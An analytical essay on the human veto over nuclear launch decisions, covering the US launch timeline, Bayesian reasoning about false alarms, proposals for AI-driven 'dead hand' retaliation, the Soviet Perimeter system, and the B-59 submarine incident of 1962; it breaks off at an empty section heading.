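# The human veto over nuclear and other high-consequence release decisions under stress

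## What a human veto over weapons release is

A human veto over weapons release is a person's power to stop a weapon from firing after other people, or a machine, have proposed or prepared the shot. Release is the step that lets the weapon fire, or lets some other irreversible action begin. Most thinking on the subject concerns nuclear weapons, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile and the people deciding whether to launch one might have only minutes, relying on sensors and computers. An air-defence crew whose system labels an airliner as an attacker faces a smaller version of the same problem.

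A veto is the power to stop a release that would otherwise go ahead. If a release needs a person's authorisation, it cannot happen until that person approves it, so they can also block it by withholding approval. A person with only a veto cannot start a release. Advisers can neither authorise nor veto, since the decision-maker can ignore them. Final authority is the power to make a decision on release that no later person or machine can reverse.

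The difference between an authorisation rule and a veto rule matters most when the person is asleep, dead, out of contact or unable to decide. A system's default state is what it does when it receives no human input. Under an authorisation rule, the default is not to fire, whereas under a veto rule it is to fire. Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, became notorious because people feared it worked the second way.

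Military writers describe these positions as in, on or out of the loop. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* includes a 2012 US Department of Defense definition, under which a person is "in the loop" when the weapon system needs a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" supervises and can stop an automated action, but the system does not wait for his approval. When the human is "out of the loop", the machine does everything. Being in the loop therefore corresponds to authorising, and being on it to vetoing. The labels suit a single step but describe a long chain poorly, because a launch process can have a human in the loop at the last step and none in the steps that produce all the information he relies on.

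### The always/never requirement

Nuclear forces must ensure that weapons always launch on a proper order and never launch without one, as Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, puts it. *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017), testimony to the US Senate by a Duke University scholar of civil-military relations, gives the reasons for both requirements. If an adversary believes that a clever first strike could leave the arsenal unusable, it has a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis. If a single weapon goes off by accident or without authority, the escalation that follows could threaten civilisation.

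Measures that prevent accidental or mistaken launches tend to make retaliation less certain, and vice versa. A default of "no launch" protects against accidents, but an attacker who kills the president or cuts his communications may then face no retaliation. One remedy is pre-delegation, which gives subordinates advance permission to fire in stated circumstances. This makes retaliation more certain, but Feaver warns that it also raises the chance that someone confused in battle will use a weapon.

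The United States pre-delegated authority to use nuclear weapons for decades, then withdrew it. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the commander of North American air defence had authority until 1992 to use low-yield nuclear weapons against an attack, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Missile submarine crews were technically able to launch without contact from higher command until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded locks.

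Tight control from the top can lead subordinates who find the rules unworkable to invent ways around them, which their superiors may not know about. Feaver describes this as a "paradox of control". He still wants people in the chain. He notes that engineers could have built a launch system with no human in it decades ago, but every generation of strategic leaders has thought the idea foolhardy. In his view, people bring risks but may also catch mistakes, and the best reforms give them more time.

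### The American launch sequence

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The National Security Council wrote this "sole authority" into policy in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. The president may seek advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) corrects the common belief that the defence secretary confirms the order.

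Feaver distinguishes cases where the military wakes the president from cases where the president wakes the military. Planners built the system for the first kind. It relies on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people and links that warn leaders and carry their orders to the forces. The main centres are NORAD, the US-Canadian aerospace warning command; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room.

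*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs the process minute by minute, assuming that Russia has fired land-based missiles at the United States and that the president decides to retaliate before they land. The right-hand column combines Blair's account with Knight-Boyle's.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step | Who can stop the sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines and send the data to the warning centres | Nobody yet; the transfer is automatic |
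| By 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack | The teams and their commanders, by reporting no confidence |
| 4–9 | Staff alert the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach | Senior officials who judge the alarm false before it reaches him |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the threat and the options | The president |
| 10–17 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in flight; the president deliberates | The president, by giving no order |
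| 17–17.5 | The president names an option and proves his identity with a code | War-room staff if the code fails; senior officers if the order is illegal |
| 18–20 | The war room sends the launch order to the crews | The president or senior officers, in the seconds before it goes out |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order's codes and unlock the missiles | Crews, if the codes do not match; refusal works only in some cases |
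| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos | Nobody, for missiles already in flight |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode | – |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to fire | The president, if a cancellation reaches the boats in time |

The radars matter because they work on a different physical principle from the satellites, so a fault in one should not cause an error in the other. But they detect missiles only about ten minutes after launch, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president under pressure may decide before the radar data arrives.

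An officer stays near the president with a briefcase, the "football", which holds a book of prepared strike options. Planners simplified the book after Jimmy Carter complained that he could not use it quickly. The president's code card, the "biscuit", only proves the president's identity. The codes that unlock the weapons are in the launch order, a message of about 150 characters.

The president has little time to think, even by the most generous estimate. The Congressional Research Service reports analysts' estimates of under ten minutes. Blair's timeline allows about seven, and his 2018 article gives six or less, after a briefing that may be cut to 30 seconds. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, arrives at two or three at best after subtracting the time needed to rule out a false alarm and launch the missiles. These are all estimates of a classified procedure, and I would not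 rely on any one of them.

The time between crews receiving the order and launching is easier to establish. Land-based missiles can fire as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order. Submarines need about 15 minutes in Knight-Boyle's account and 12 in that of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group. After leaving its silo, a missile remains vulnerable to incoming warheads until it gains altitude. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), put the time from presidential decision to high altitude at about seven minutes.

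An attack from submarines near the American coast would leave even less time, since the missiles could arrive in about 15 minutes. On Blair's timetable, the first warheads would land while the president was still deliberating, so every step would have to be shortened for the country to respond before being hit.

Current policy lets the president "ride out" a nuclear attack before responding, as Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*. Talk of having only minutes to decide tends to hide this option. The deadline comes mainly from the land-based missiles, which sit in silos at known locations, and from the vulnerability of the command system. Submarines at sea can fire later. A 2019 proposal from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, goes further with "decide under attack", which would let the president order a response that begins only at a later hour. If he could still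 cancel before then, the order would turn an authorisation into a veto, because the strike would go ahead unless he said no.

### Who can refuse the president

In *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler* (2017), Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, says that officers must question an illegal order and ultimately refuse it. An order is illegal here if it violates the law of war, which requires that a strike be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians and keep civilian harm in proportion. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

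Blair doubts that this protects anyone. The Pentagon war room normally sends the order straight to the crews, and STRATCOM receives it at the same moment they do, so a cancellation from STRATCOM would almost certainly come too late. The duty also doesn't cover orders that are terrible but legal. Kehler's confidence seems to me to fit the case where the president contacts the military first, no missiles are in the air, and senior officers have time to ask why he is calling. Blair's objection is hard to answer when the country is under attack.

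The duty to push back on a nuclear strike order falls on senior officers and the defence secretary, according to a former Pentagon official's 2017 Senate testimony, reported in The Hill's *Retired general says officers can refuse nuclear strike order, but process murky*. Launch crews cannot do this because they do not know why the order came or whether an attack is under way, and they may presume that an order with valid codes is lawful.

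In the missile fields, one crew's refusal also does little to prevent a launch. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews' votes are enough to launch. The missiles would still launch if all six officers in the other three crews refused. A submarine launch reportedly requires four people, so a single refusal might hold back that boat's missiles.

Kehler also says that the president can terminate nuclear operations. That can only mean stopping weapons that have not yet been launched. Bombers allow by far the most time to reconsider, because they need eight hours or more to reach their targets.

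### Where machines enter the chain

Much of this sequence is already automatic. Satellites transmit their detections without human input, computers predict where the missiles will land, and launch computers aim American missiles once a crew has entered the number of the chosen plan. None of this requires artificial intelligence (AI) in the modern sense of systems that learn patterns from data.

AI could be used at several points before the decision. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, suggests it could detect an attack faster, combine data from many sensors into one picture, and recommend which targets to strike or drop. Dumbacher thinks that most of the current American modernisation replaces analogue equipment with digital, with planning, intelligence integration and early warning as the likely exceptions. For transmission, Saalman's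 *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026) lists diagnostics for NC3 equipment, including a communications terminal for aircrews, among the possible current uses of AI. It is not publicly known which of these uses any country's nuclear command has adopted.

Nobody serious proposes letting a computer make the launch decision, and the nuclear powers have pledged in various wordings to leave it to humans. *Nukes and AI* also raises the concern that a president might approve one strike option and autonomous weapons already in the region would then find and hit its targets without further approval. No American nuclear delivery system works this way today. If one did, a single approval would cover a long series of releases that no person had reviewed.

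The harder problem is the information a human receives before deciding. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article, describes a hypothetical, fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. A human remains in the loop, but everything he knows about the attack comes from the system whose advice he is supposed to judge. People also tend to defer to a computer's conclusions even when other evidence contradicts them, which psychologists call automation bias.

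### Vetoing a machine, a subordinate or a superior

To veto a machine, a person needs a reason to think it is wrong, which requires information that did not pass through it. If the only screen in the room shows an attack, neither rank nor courage can supply that information.

The president can legally veto his subordinates just by declining, but the pressure to launch makes this difficult. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack", and calls this "jamming" the president. Formally, nothing launches unless the president authorises it, but in the conference, with the options in front of him and every officer on the line expecting an answer, his position is much closer to having to stop something already in motion.

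Vetoing a superior puts the burden on the person with less authority and usually less information. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by President Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to check any launch order from Nixon with him or with Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Knight-Boyle notes that the officials would have had no obligation to follow Schlesinger's instruction. An officer who disobeys a lawful order risks up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime, but an officer also has a duty to disobey an unlawful order. A launch officer in an underground control centre has almost no way to tell whether an order is lawful.

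## Theoretical arguments for and against a human veto

A person with a veto will stop some mistaken launches and may also stop some justified ones. Supporters of the veto think a mistaken launch is both more likely and worse than a failure to launch when justified. Critics think an enemy who expects hesitation will be more tempted to attack. Much of the disagreement is about how likely an alarm is to be real.

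### Why most alarms are false

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent sensor will give more false alarms than real ones. Take an example with purely illustrative numbers. On any day the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

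(0.0001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.999 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

Over a million days, there would be about 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect nearly all of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 100 of the 1,100 alarms would be real.

A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. It would repeat only about one of the 1,000 false alarms while still confirming nearly all of the real attacks. When both sensors report an attack, the report would be correct about 99% of the time.

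Now suppose that a tenth of the false alarms come from something that affects both sensors, such as a bug in shared software or an intruder in the network that carries their signals. This is a common-cause error, a single fault that causes two checks to fail at once, so the checks are not independent. Both sensors would give a false alarm on about 100 of the million days, the same as the number of days with real attacks. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is now only 50%.

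| Evidence of an attack | Real attacks per million days | False alarms per million days | Chance that the attack is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors agree | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors agree, but a tenth of false alarms have a common cause | 100 | 101 | 50% |

American warning centres pair satellites with radars. This protects against something in the sky that fools one kind of sensor, but not against a fault in the computers that combine the two signals.

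A person who sees only the machine's display can't tell the second row of the table from the third, because in both the screen shows two sensors in agreement. If he approves the launch whenever they agree, he does what an automatic system would have done, and his veto adds nothing. He can do better only with information from another source. Suppose he puts the chance of a real attack at 50%, then learns something ten times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, such as that the enemy's head of government is visiting the defending country's capital that day. The chance of a real attack drops to about 9%. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet watch officer who judged a 1983 warning to be false, reasoned similarly that a real first strike would have involved far more than the five missiles on his screen.

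The example depends heavily on the assumed daily chance of an attack. A chance of 1 in 10,000 implies an attack about every 27 years, which is far too pessimistic for peacetime. At a tenth of that rate, if both of the imperfectly independent sensors reported an attack, the chance that it was real would be only about 9%. But in a grave crisis the daily chance might be 1 in 100, and an alarm from a single sensor would be real about 91% of the time. The rarity of attacks is therefore a strong reason to doubt an alarm that comes without a preceding crisis, but a much weaker one during a war between nuclear powers.

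The sensor's error rates are also uncertain. Peacetime operation shows how often it gives false alarms, but nobody has a record of real nuclear attacks to test it on. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that engineers would have to train a machine-learning warning system on simulated attacks, which makes a hidden flaw more likely. Any such flaw would also affect the confidence figure shown on the screen.

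### Irreversibility, context and responsibility

The second argument for a veto is that nobody can undo a launch. The Modern War Institute quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that the military's chief purpose had until then been to win wars, and that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". On Brodie's view, a military that starts a war by mistake has failed at its chief purpose.

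The economist Thomas Schelling explained how a war could begin even if neither side wants one. Each side may strike because it fears that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear. Faster forces make this worse because waiting becomes more dangerous. An article in War on the Rocks that applies Schelling's ideas to AI adds that faster decisions with less human involvement introduce more chance into a crisis and more ways for it to escalate by accident. If both sides automated their responses, one machine's error could trigger the other machine before anyone had contacted the other side.

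Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, builds on both writers in "Salvific User Error" (*Survival* 68.2, 2026). According to RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, Orlando takes from Brodie and Schelling the idea that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, and thinks all three depend on people. He argues that the supposed defects of human decision-makers, such as doubt and fear, have helped keep deterrence stable. For example, a perfectly obedient officer in Petrov's position would have reported the false alarm as an attack.

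Critics of the veto can answer that waiting may also be irreversible, because an attack could destroy the forces or kill the leaders needed to respond. This objection is strong for a country whose weapons would not survive an attack. If some weapons would survive, a leader who waits can still launch later but could not undo a launch already made.

The third argument is that the decision depends on political context. A sensor can measure a rocket's heat, but not whether a recent ultimatum was a bluff. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Vaddi calls nuclear use "inherently a political decision" and says that the American system leaves room for a president's own experience and judgement.

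Jordan Schneider, who hosts the discussion, is less sure that people will keep this advantage. He would already choose a driverless taxi over an average human driver, and expects AI agents to analyse intelligence more carefully than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old". Peters (2026), who works at the conservative Heritage Foundation, partly agrees in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. He argues that if AI models predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them, but he still wants people to make the decision.

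Better predictions are a reason to give the decision-maker more help, and a reason to remove him only if he has nothing to add. An AI system can leave him with nothing to add by shaping everything he sees. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that commanders under pressure will receive a computer-generated list of responses that omits more creative solutions. Their knowledge of context would then do little good, because they would be choosing among options the machine had selected.

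The last argument for the veto is that someone must be accountable for the release. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2025) says that AI lacks "the profound sense of responsibility that keeps leaders grounded". Peters reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to "the authority and accountability vested in humans".

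Accountability is a weak argument for a human veto if it rests on punishment, since a nuclear war might leave no court to try anyone. It makes more sense as an argument about behavior before the launch, because a person who expects to answer for thousands or millions of deaths will look harder for a mistake. But the same expectation might make him hesitate when the attack is real. It also seems unfair to hold him responsible if he had only two minutes to look at a display he could not check. Automation would shift responsibility to the president who approved the response in advance and the engineers who built the system. Kimball notes that countries accept the principle of a human in the loop but have no agreed mechanism for holding anyone to account.

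### The case for certain retaliation

The case against the veto starts from deterrence. A veto gives an enemy reason to hope that no retaliation will come, because the leader might be dead or might reasonably see no point in killing millions of people once his own country is lost. This side can also draw on Schelling, who showed that people can make a threat more credible by giving up their freedom to back down, and an automatic response gives up that freedom completely.

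Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, made the best-known modern proposal of this kind. They worry about what they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach their targets, and missiles had already cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might not appear on radar at all, and could destroy command posts before the main attack.

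Under their proposal, the president would decide ahead of time how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. The president would have authorised the launch without knowing when it would happen or on what evidence, and nobody could veto it at the time.

Lowther and McGiffin also consider three alternatives. The United States could build forces that are better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence shows an attack is coming. Or it could place its own fast weapons near its adversaries to frighten them into arms control. They see drawbacks in all three, but admit that "artificial intelligence is no panacea". They note that a program can master the board game Go by playing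 itself repeatedly, but can't practice nuclear war that way. They say they mainly want people to face the shrinking time to respond to an attack, whichever solution the country picks.

Automating the release decision only partly addresses the threat used to justify it. Many of the weapons cited, such as cruise missiles, are dangerous because they are hard to detect, and automation saves time only after detection. Making the system sensitive enough to detect fainter signs of an attack would probably produce more false alarms, with no person left to catch them.

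O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Another article in War on the Rocks cited failures of automation elsewhere, including the flight-control software behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the trading systems that contributed to the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value in minutes. It also warned that a third party could hack an automated launch system and start a war between its enemies.

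Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who joined the ChinaTalk discussion, thinks that removing people from the decision adds "substantial risk for minimal benefit". The president would face a few very stressful minutes, but the United States has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders, and McGuire is confident that its officers would carry out a valid order. Horowitz adds that leaders generally dislike limiting their own choices about escalation. Armed forces also want control over their most destructive weapons, so they are unlikely to adopt a machine that fires without them.

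Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" is a more theoretical reply. Deterrence can work without certain retaliation, so long as the attacker cannot be confident of escaping it. Even a 20% chance of losing every major city is a very good reason not to attack. Orlando concedes a related point to supporters of automation. According to RTVI, he thinks some nuclear powers may eventually hand launch decisions to AI, and that an attacker who suspects this will be more cautious, much like one facing a madman. But he concludes that adopting such a system would bring no security benefit. If the suspicion alone deters, a country can get most of the deterrent benefit without building the system.

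The shortage of time is a better argument for faster warning than for removing the veto. Horowitz suggests that an algorithm which recognised a launch sooner could give the leader, who would still make the decision, more time to think. That gain might not last, however, as Kimball expects AI to speed up warfare as a whole, leaving less time for human judgement.

Critics also point out that people make mistakes. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* argues that an operator facing a false alarm is more likely to succumb to stress and bias, and that AI could better distinguish real attacks from false alarms. Horowitz agrees that tired, angry or badly trained people make errors that cost lives, but warns that operators may trust a machine too much to catch its mistakes.

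This objection applies more to a person who can order a launch than to one who can only stop it. A frightened president with sole authority might start a war over a false alarm. The worst a frightened officer with only a veto can do is let through a mistaken launch that would have happened without him, or block a justified one.

### Pre-delegation and the Soviet Perimeter system

Pre-delegation is another answer to the fear that an attack will kill the leader, and it keeps the decision with people, though not with the president. Its main difficulty is deciding how far down the authority should go, since each step down gives more people the power to start a nuclear war. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Schneider asks whether authority should pass to a 50-year-old in Nebraska or a 35-year-old in West Germany.

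An officer with delegated authority can refuse to use it, which a machine can't. But he is likely to know less than the president would, especially if he has lost contact with everyone above him. Horowitz thinks fear of losing a fast conventional war could push states towards both pre-delegation and launch on warning (firing on sensor reports before any warhead has landed).

Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", seems to have combined pre-delegated launch authority with an automatic check of whether the conditions for using it had been met. David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* describes the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that it grew out of a fear in the late 1970s of "decapitation", a strike that kills the leadership. NATO was then preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe.

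According to Horowitz, most accounts describe the same basic steps. If Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the Soviet General Staff and wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders. It would also fire communication rockets to transmit orders to launch at the United States, since the attack might have destroyed the ordinary radio and cable links.

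Nobody outside the Russian government can be sure how much of this is right. Horowitz says there is disagreement over how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Lowther and McGiffin, drawing on Hoffman, say it became automatic once the leadership had given an order and was meant only for a crisis in which leaders feared losing control of their forces. They also cite Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s and has said that Perimeter still works and has been improved.

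The most direct testimony comes from a 1993 interview with Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, notes of which appear in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Surikov said that he and his team designed a system that used seismic, light and radiation sensors and would launch the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. His institute's director and the Communist Party secretary for military industry accepted the concept. Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on another general's advice, and the automatic trigger "was never realized".

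Surikov's account can be reconciled with the others if the system that entered service kept the rockets and sensors but replaced the trigger with a human crew. This inference rests partly on an interviewer's notes of one engineer's memory. If correct, it would matter a great deal for the veto, because the system would depend on a crew that could decline to act.

Defenders of Perimeter argue that it made a mistaken launch less likely. Without it, a Soviet leader who received a warning had to either fire on evidence that might be false or wait for a strike that might leave him unable to respond. Perimeter let him wait, because once he activated it, retaliation would follow a real attack even if he was dead. A false warning would not lead to a launch, because there would be no explosions. Ground shocks, flashes and radiation are also much better evidence of an attack than a satellite image of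 what may be a rocket.

Surikov's testimony lends this some support. He told Hines that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not believe their missiles, launch systems and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively. He thought this drew them towards striking first, with launch during an attack as a less attractive fallback. A reliable way to retaliate afterwards would have eased the pressure to do either. Akhromeev, whom Hines and colleagues also interviewed, disagreed about striking first. He said that it had not been technically possible until very recently, and that the decision would have taken so long that they could only respond. Both men described a leadership with very little time.

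The defence of the system has weak points. An accidental nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, together with a communications failure, might have looked like the circumstances the system was built for. The system's calming effect depended on leaders trusting it enough to wait, and nobody can now check whether they did. The effect would have been just as strong with a crew making the final decision, so it is not an argument for removing people.

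Perimeter's defenders say it allowed leaders to postpone the decision to retaliate. That argument gives little support to Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American system, which borrowed Perimeter's nickname, "Dead Hand". Perimeter reportedly waited for silence from Moscow and, in Surikov's design, for signs of actual explosions. The American system would choose a response from its own assessment of "the inbound threat" while the weapons were still on their way, which would automate the decision instead of letting leaders postpone it.

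### When a veto is worth keeping

These arguments can be put into one condition. Suppose a system has proposed a launch and will carry it out unless a person stops it. The veto is worth keeping if:

(1 − q) × a × L_F > q × b × L_T

Here q is the chance that the attack is real, given everything the system has detected. The person stops a share a of false launches and a share b of warranted ones. L_F is the loss from a false launch, and L_T is the loss from blocking a warranted one. The left side is therefore the expected harm that the veto prevents, and the right side is the expected harm that it causes.

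Suppose, again for illustration, that the person stops 60% of false launches and 30% of warranted ones, and that the two losses are equal. If q is 50%, as with the two sensors that share some faults, the left side is 0.30 and the right side is 0.15, so the veto is worth keeping. If q is 99%, the left side falls to 0.006 and the right side rises to 0.297. The veto is then worth keeping only if a false launch is at least about 50 times as bad as blocking a warranted one. Common-cause error matters to the argument because someone who wrongly believes the sensors are independent will overestimate q, and so will think the veto is a liability when it may be needed.

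A person who approves everything has an a and a b of zero, so his veto has no value. A person who refuses at random has an a equal to b. His veto can still satisfy the condition if false launches are likely or harmful enough, but a random device could replace him. Training, rest and independent information matter because they can raise a without raising b.

Supporters of automatic retaliation would object that the condition treats q as fixed. If the enemy learns that the person often refuses, it may attack more often, which would make a larger share of alarms real. This deterrence argument is a fair criticism, but how much it matters depends on whether one refusal prevents retaliation or only delays it.

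Blocking a warranted launch might only delay the response, mainly because of submarines at sea. If a country's weapons all sit in silos that the enemy can hit, the veto may lose the entire response, and L_T is very large. If submarines would survive, the president can still order a response hours or days later. The country loses its silo missiles and the chance to hit some targets early, perhaps before the enemy fires more weapons from them. The veto doesn't cause the deaths under the incoming warheads, since launching would not have stopped those warheads. If the surviving submarines reduce L_T to a hundredth of L_F, then in the example with q at 99%, the right side is about 0.003 and the left side is 0.006, so the veto is worth keeping even though the attack is almost certainly real.

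Surviving submarines also weaken the case for deciding within minutes. The condition compares a veto with automatic launch, but a country could instead choose never to launch on warning. If L_T is a hundredth of L_F and q is 50%, that policy does better than the person in the example, because he still lets 40% of false launches through. A veto is most useful to a country that isn't confident enough in its surviving forces to give up launch on warning.

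The submarines must survive, and someone with authority must also be alive and able to communicate with them. The leaders Surikov described doubted their communications as well as their missiles. Hardened command posts and a clear line of succession therefore lower L_T much as submarines do.

Horowitz predicts that the more confident states are that they could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. That confidence depends partly on submarines staying hidden, which is uncertain. In the ChinaTalk discussion, McGuire says he is "profoundly worried" about this because AI is good at finding faint signals in noise, and he would not bet on submarines staying hidden even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi thinks such detection is not close, but that even a 10% rise in the risk to submarines might change how the United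 States deploys its forces.

Horowitz is more sceptical. Underwater drones have limited size and power, and the physics of underwater communication makes it hard to report a submarine's position in real time. Covering even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take a very large number of sensors. If McGuire is right, L_T will rise and states will feel more pressure to drop the veto, even though their sensors will give as many false alarms as before.

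## The Soviet submarine B-59 in October 1962

The best-known story of one person stopping a nuclear launch comes from the Soviet submarine B-59. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships and aircraft were hunting it in the Sargasso Sea, in the western Atlantic. In the popular version, Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered his crew to fire a nuclear torpedo, the rules required three officers to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Several witnesses say that Savitsky called for the torpedo, although they disagree about when and where. There is much weaker evidence that the rules required three officers to agree or that Arkhipov refused.

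### The torpedo and the orders for its use

On the night of 1 October, four diesel-electric submarines left the Kola Bay in northern Russia for the Cuban port of Mariel. They were B-4, B-36, B-59 and B-130, of a type NATO called Foxtrot. Each could carry 22 torpedoes and had one with a nuclear warhead. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) puts the warhead's yield at about 15 kilotons, close to that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans did not know that the submarines had nuclear weapons.

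Accounts differ on when a captain could use the torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that the captains had oral instructions to fire it if an American attack holed the boat. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded B-4, remembered three situations in which captains could use it and advice to "use the nuclear weapons first", according to The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis When Soviet Subs Nearly Used Nuclear Arms*. But Burr and Blanton write that the officer responsible for the weapon's security on B-130 told his captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters.

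Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and was travelling on B-59. His only known public statement about the incident is a talk at a Moscow conference (Arkhipov, 1997, *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*). He quoted the captains' battle instructions, which allowed them to use conventional weapons on the order of the navy's commander-in-chief or in response to an armed attack. The passage he quoted does not mention nuclear weapons.

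The oral and written orders may both have been real. If so, Moscow had orally given four captains advance authority to use nuclear weapons, while at least one security officer was following a stricter rule.

### Cut off from Moscow

The captains could barely communicate with Moscow. *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea*, by B-36's commander, Dubivko, recalls that he reported to naval headquarters 48 times that he had surfaced and got an answer only on the last attempt. To get a reply, a submarine had to come up to periscope depth, sometimes after hours of evading the ships above.

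The crews followed the crisis mainly by listening to American radio. Dubivko's team heard that President Kennedy had warned of a possible thermonuclear conflict and that camps for Russian prisoners were being built in Florida. Arkhipov says the submariners understood that the situation was tense, but learned how close war had been only after they got home. An admiral told them, "We did not even expect you to come back alive."

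Under a US Navy notice of 24 October, ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals" to tell a submarine to surface heading east. The State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet foreign ministry, but the Soviet commanders have said in interviews that it never reached them. Peace News, in an article that draws on the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, reports that B-59 received the message before diving on 25 October, and the book may give the same account.

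Even a crew that knew the procedure might not have recognised the signal. Some of the explosives were practice depth charges about the size of hand grenades, and others were actual hand grenades. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer Beale, said in 2002 that he and his shipmates resented having to use charges that only made a loud bang. According to a press report posted by the National Security Archive (2022), they packed grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins down until the cardboard fell apart deep underwater. Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio-intercept team, compared the noise to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer.

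### Heat, air, water and batteries

The Foxtrots were unsuited to tropical water, which was about 30°C. Arkhipov and Dubivko left figures or descriptions of the conditions, as did Orlov in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*.

| | Orlov, on B-59 | Arkhipov, on the brigade's submarines | Dubivko, on B-36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | 45–50°C, and up to 60°C in the engine compartment | 50°C, and 60–65°C in the diesel compartments and sonar cabins | 60–65°C in the engine and battery compartments, 40–45°C at the bow and stern |
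| Carbon dioxide | "Practically deadly"; no figure | "Several times exceeding the norm (1.2%)" | No figure |
| Drinking water | Not mentioned | Lacking; no figure | 250 grams a day for each man |
| Battery | Flat, with only emergency lighting | Charging often interrupted | Flat before surfacing; recharging took 36 hours instead of 10–12 |
| Crew | Men on duty fainted one after another | Many fainted, then went back to work after a rest | Men often fainted 15–20 minutes into a shift |

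Only Orlov's figures are specifically about B-59. The water ration comes from B-36, and neither witness from B-59 gives one. Arkhipov's carbon dioxide figure is ambiguous, because 1.2% could be the level in the air or the norm that the air exceeded several times over. Going by laboratory experiments on bad air, the two readings imply quite different effects on the officers' judgement.

Some of the numbers may be exaggerated. Dubivko says his crew lost about a third of their body weight, and the National Security Archive cites a loss of 30–40% from the October 1962 diary of the submariner Anatoly Andreyev. That would be close to starvation, yet Dubivko's engineers built one working diesel engine out of two broken ones on the way home. But a report written by fleet headquarters after the boats returned also describes terrible conditions, so the general picture doesn't depend on memories recorded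 in old age.

### The witnesses' accounts

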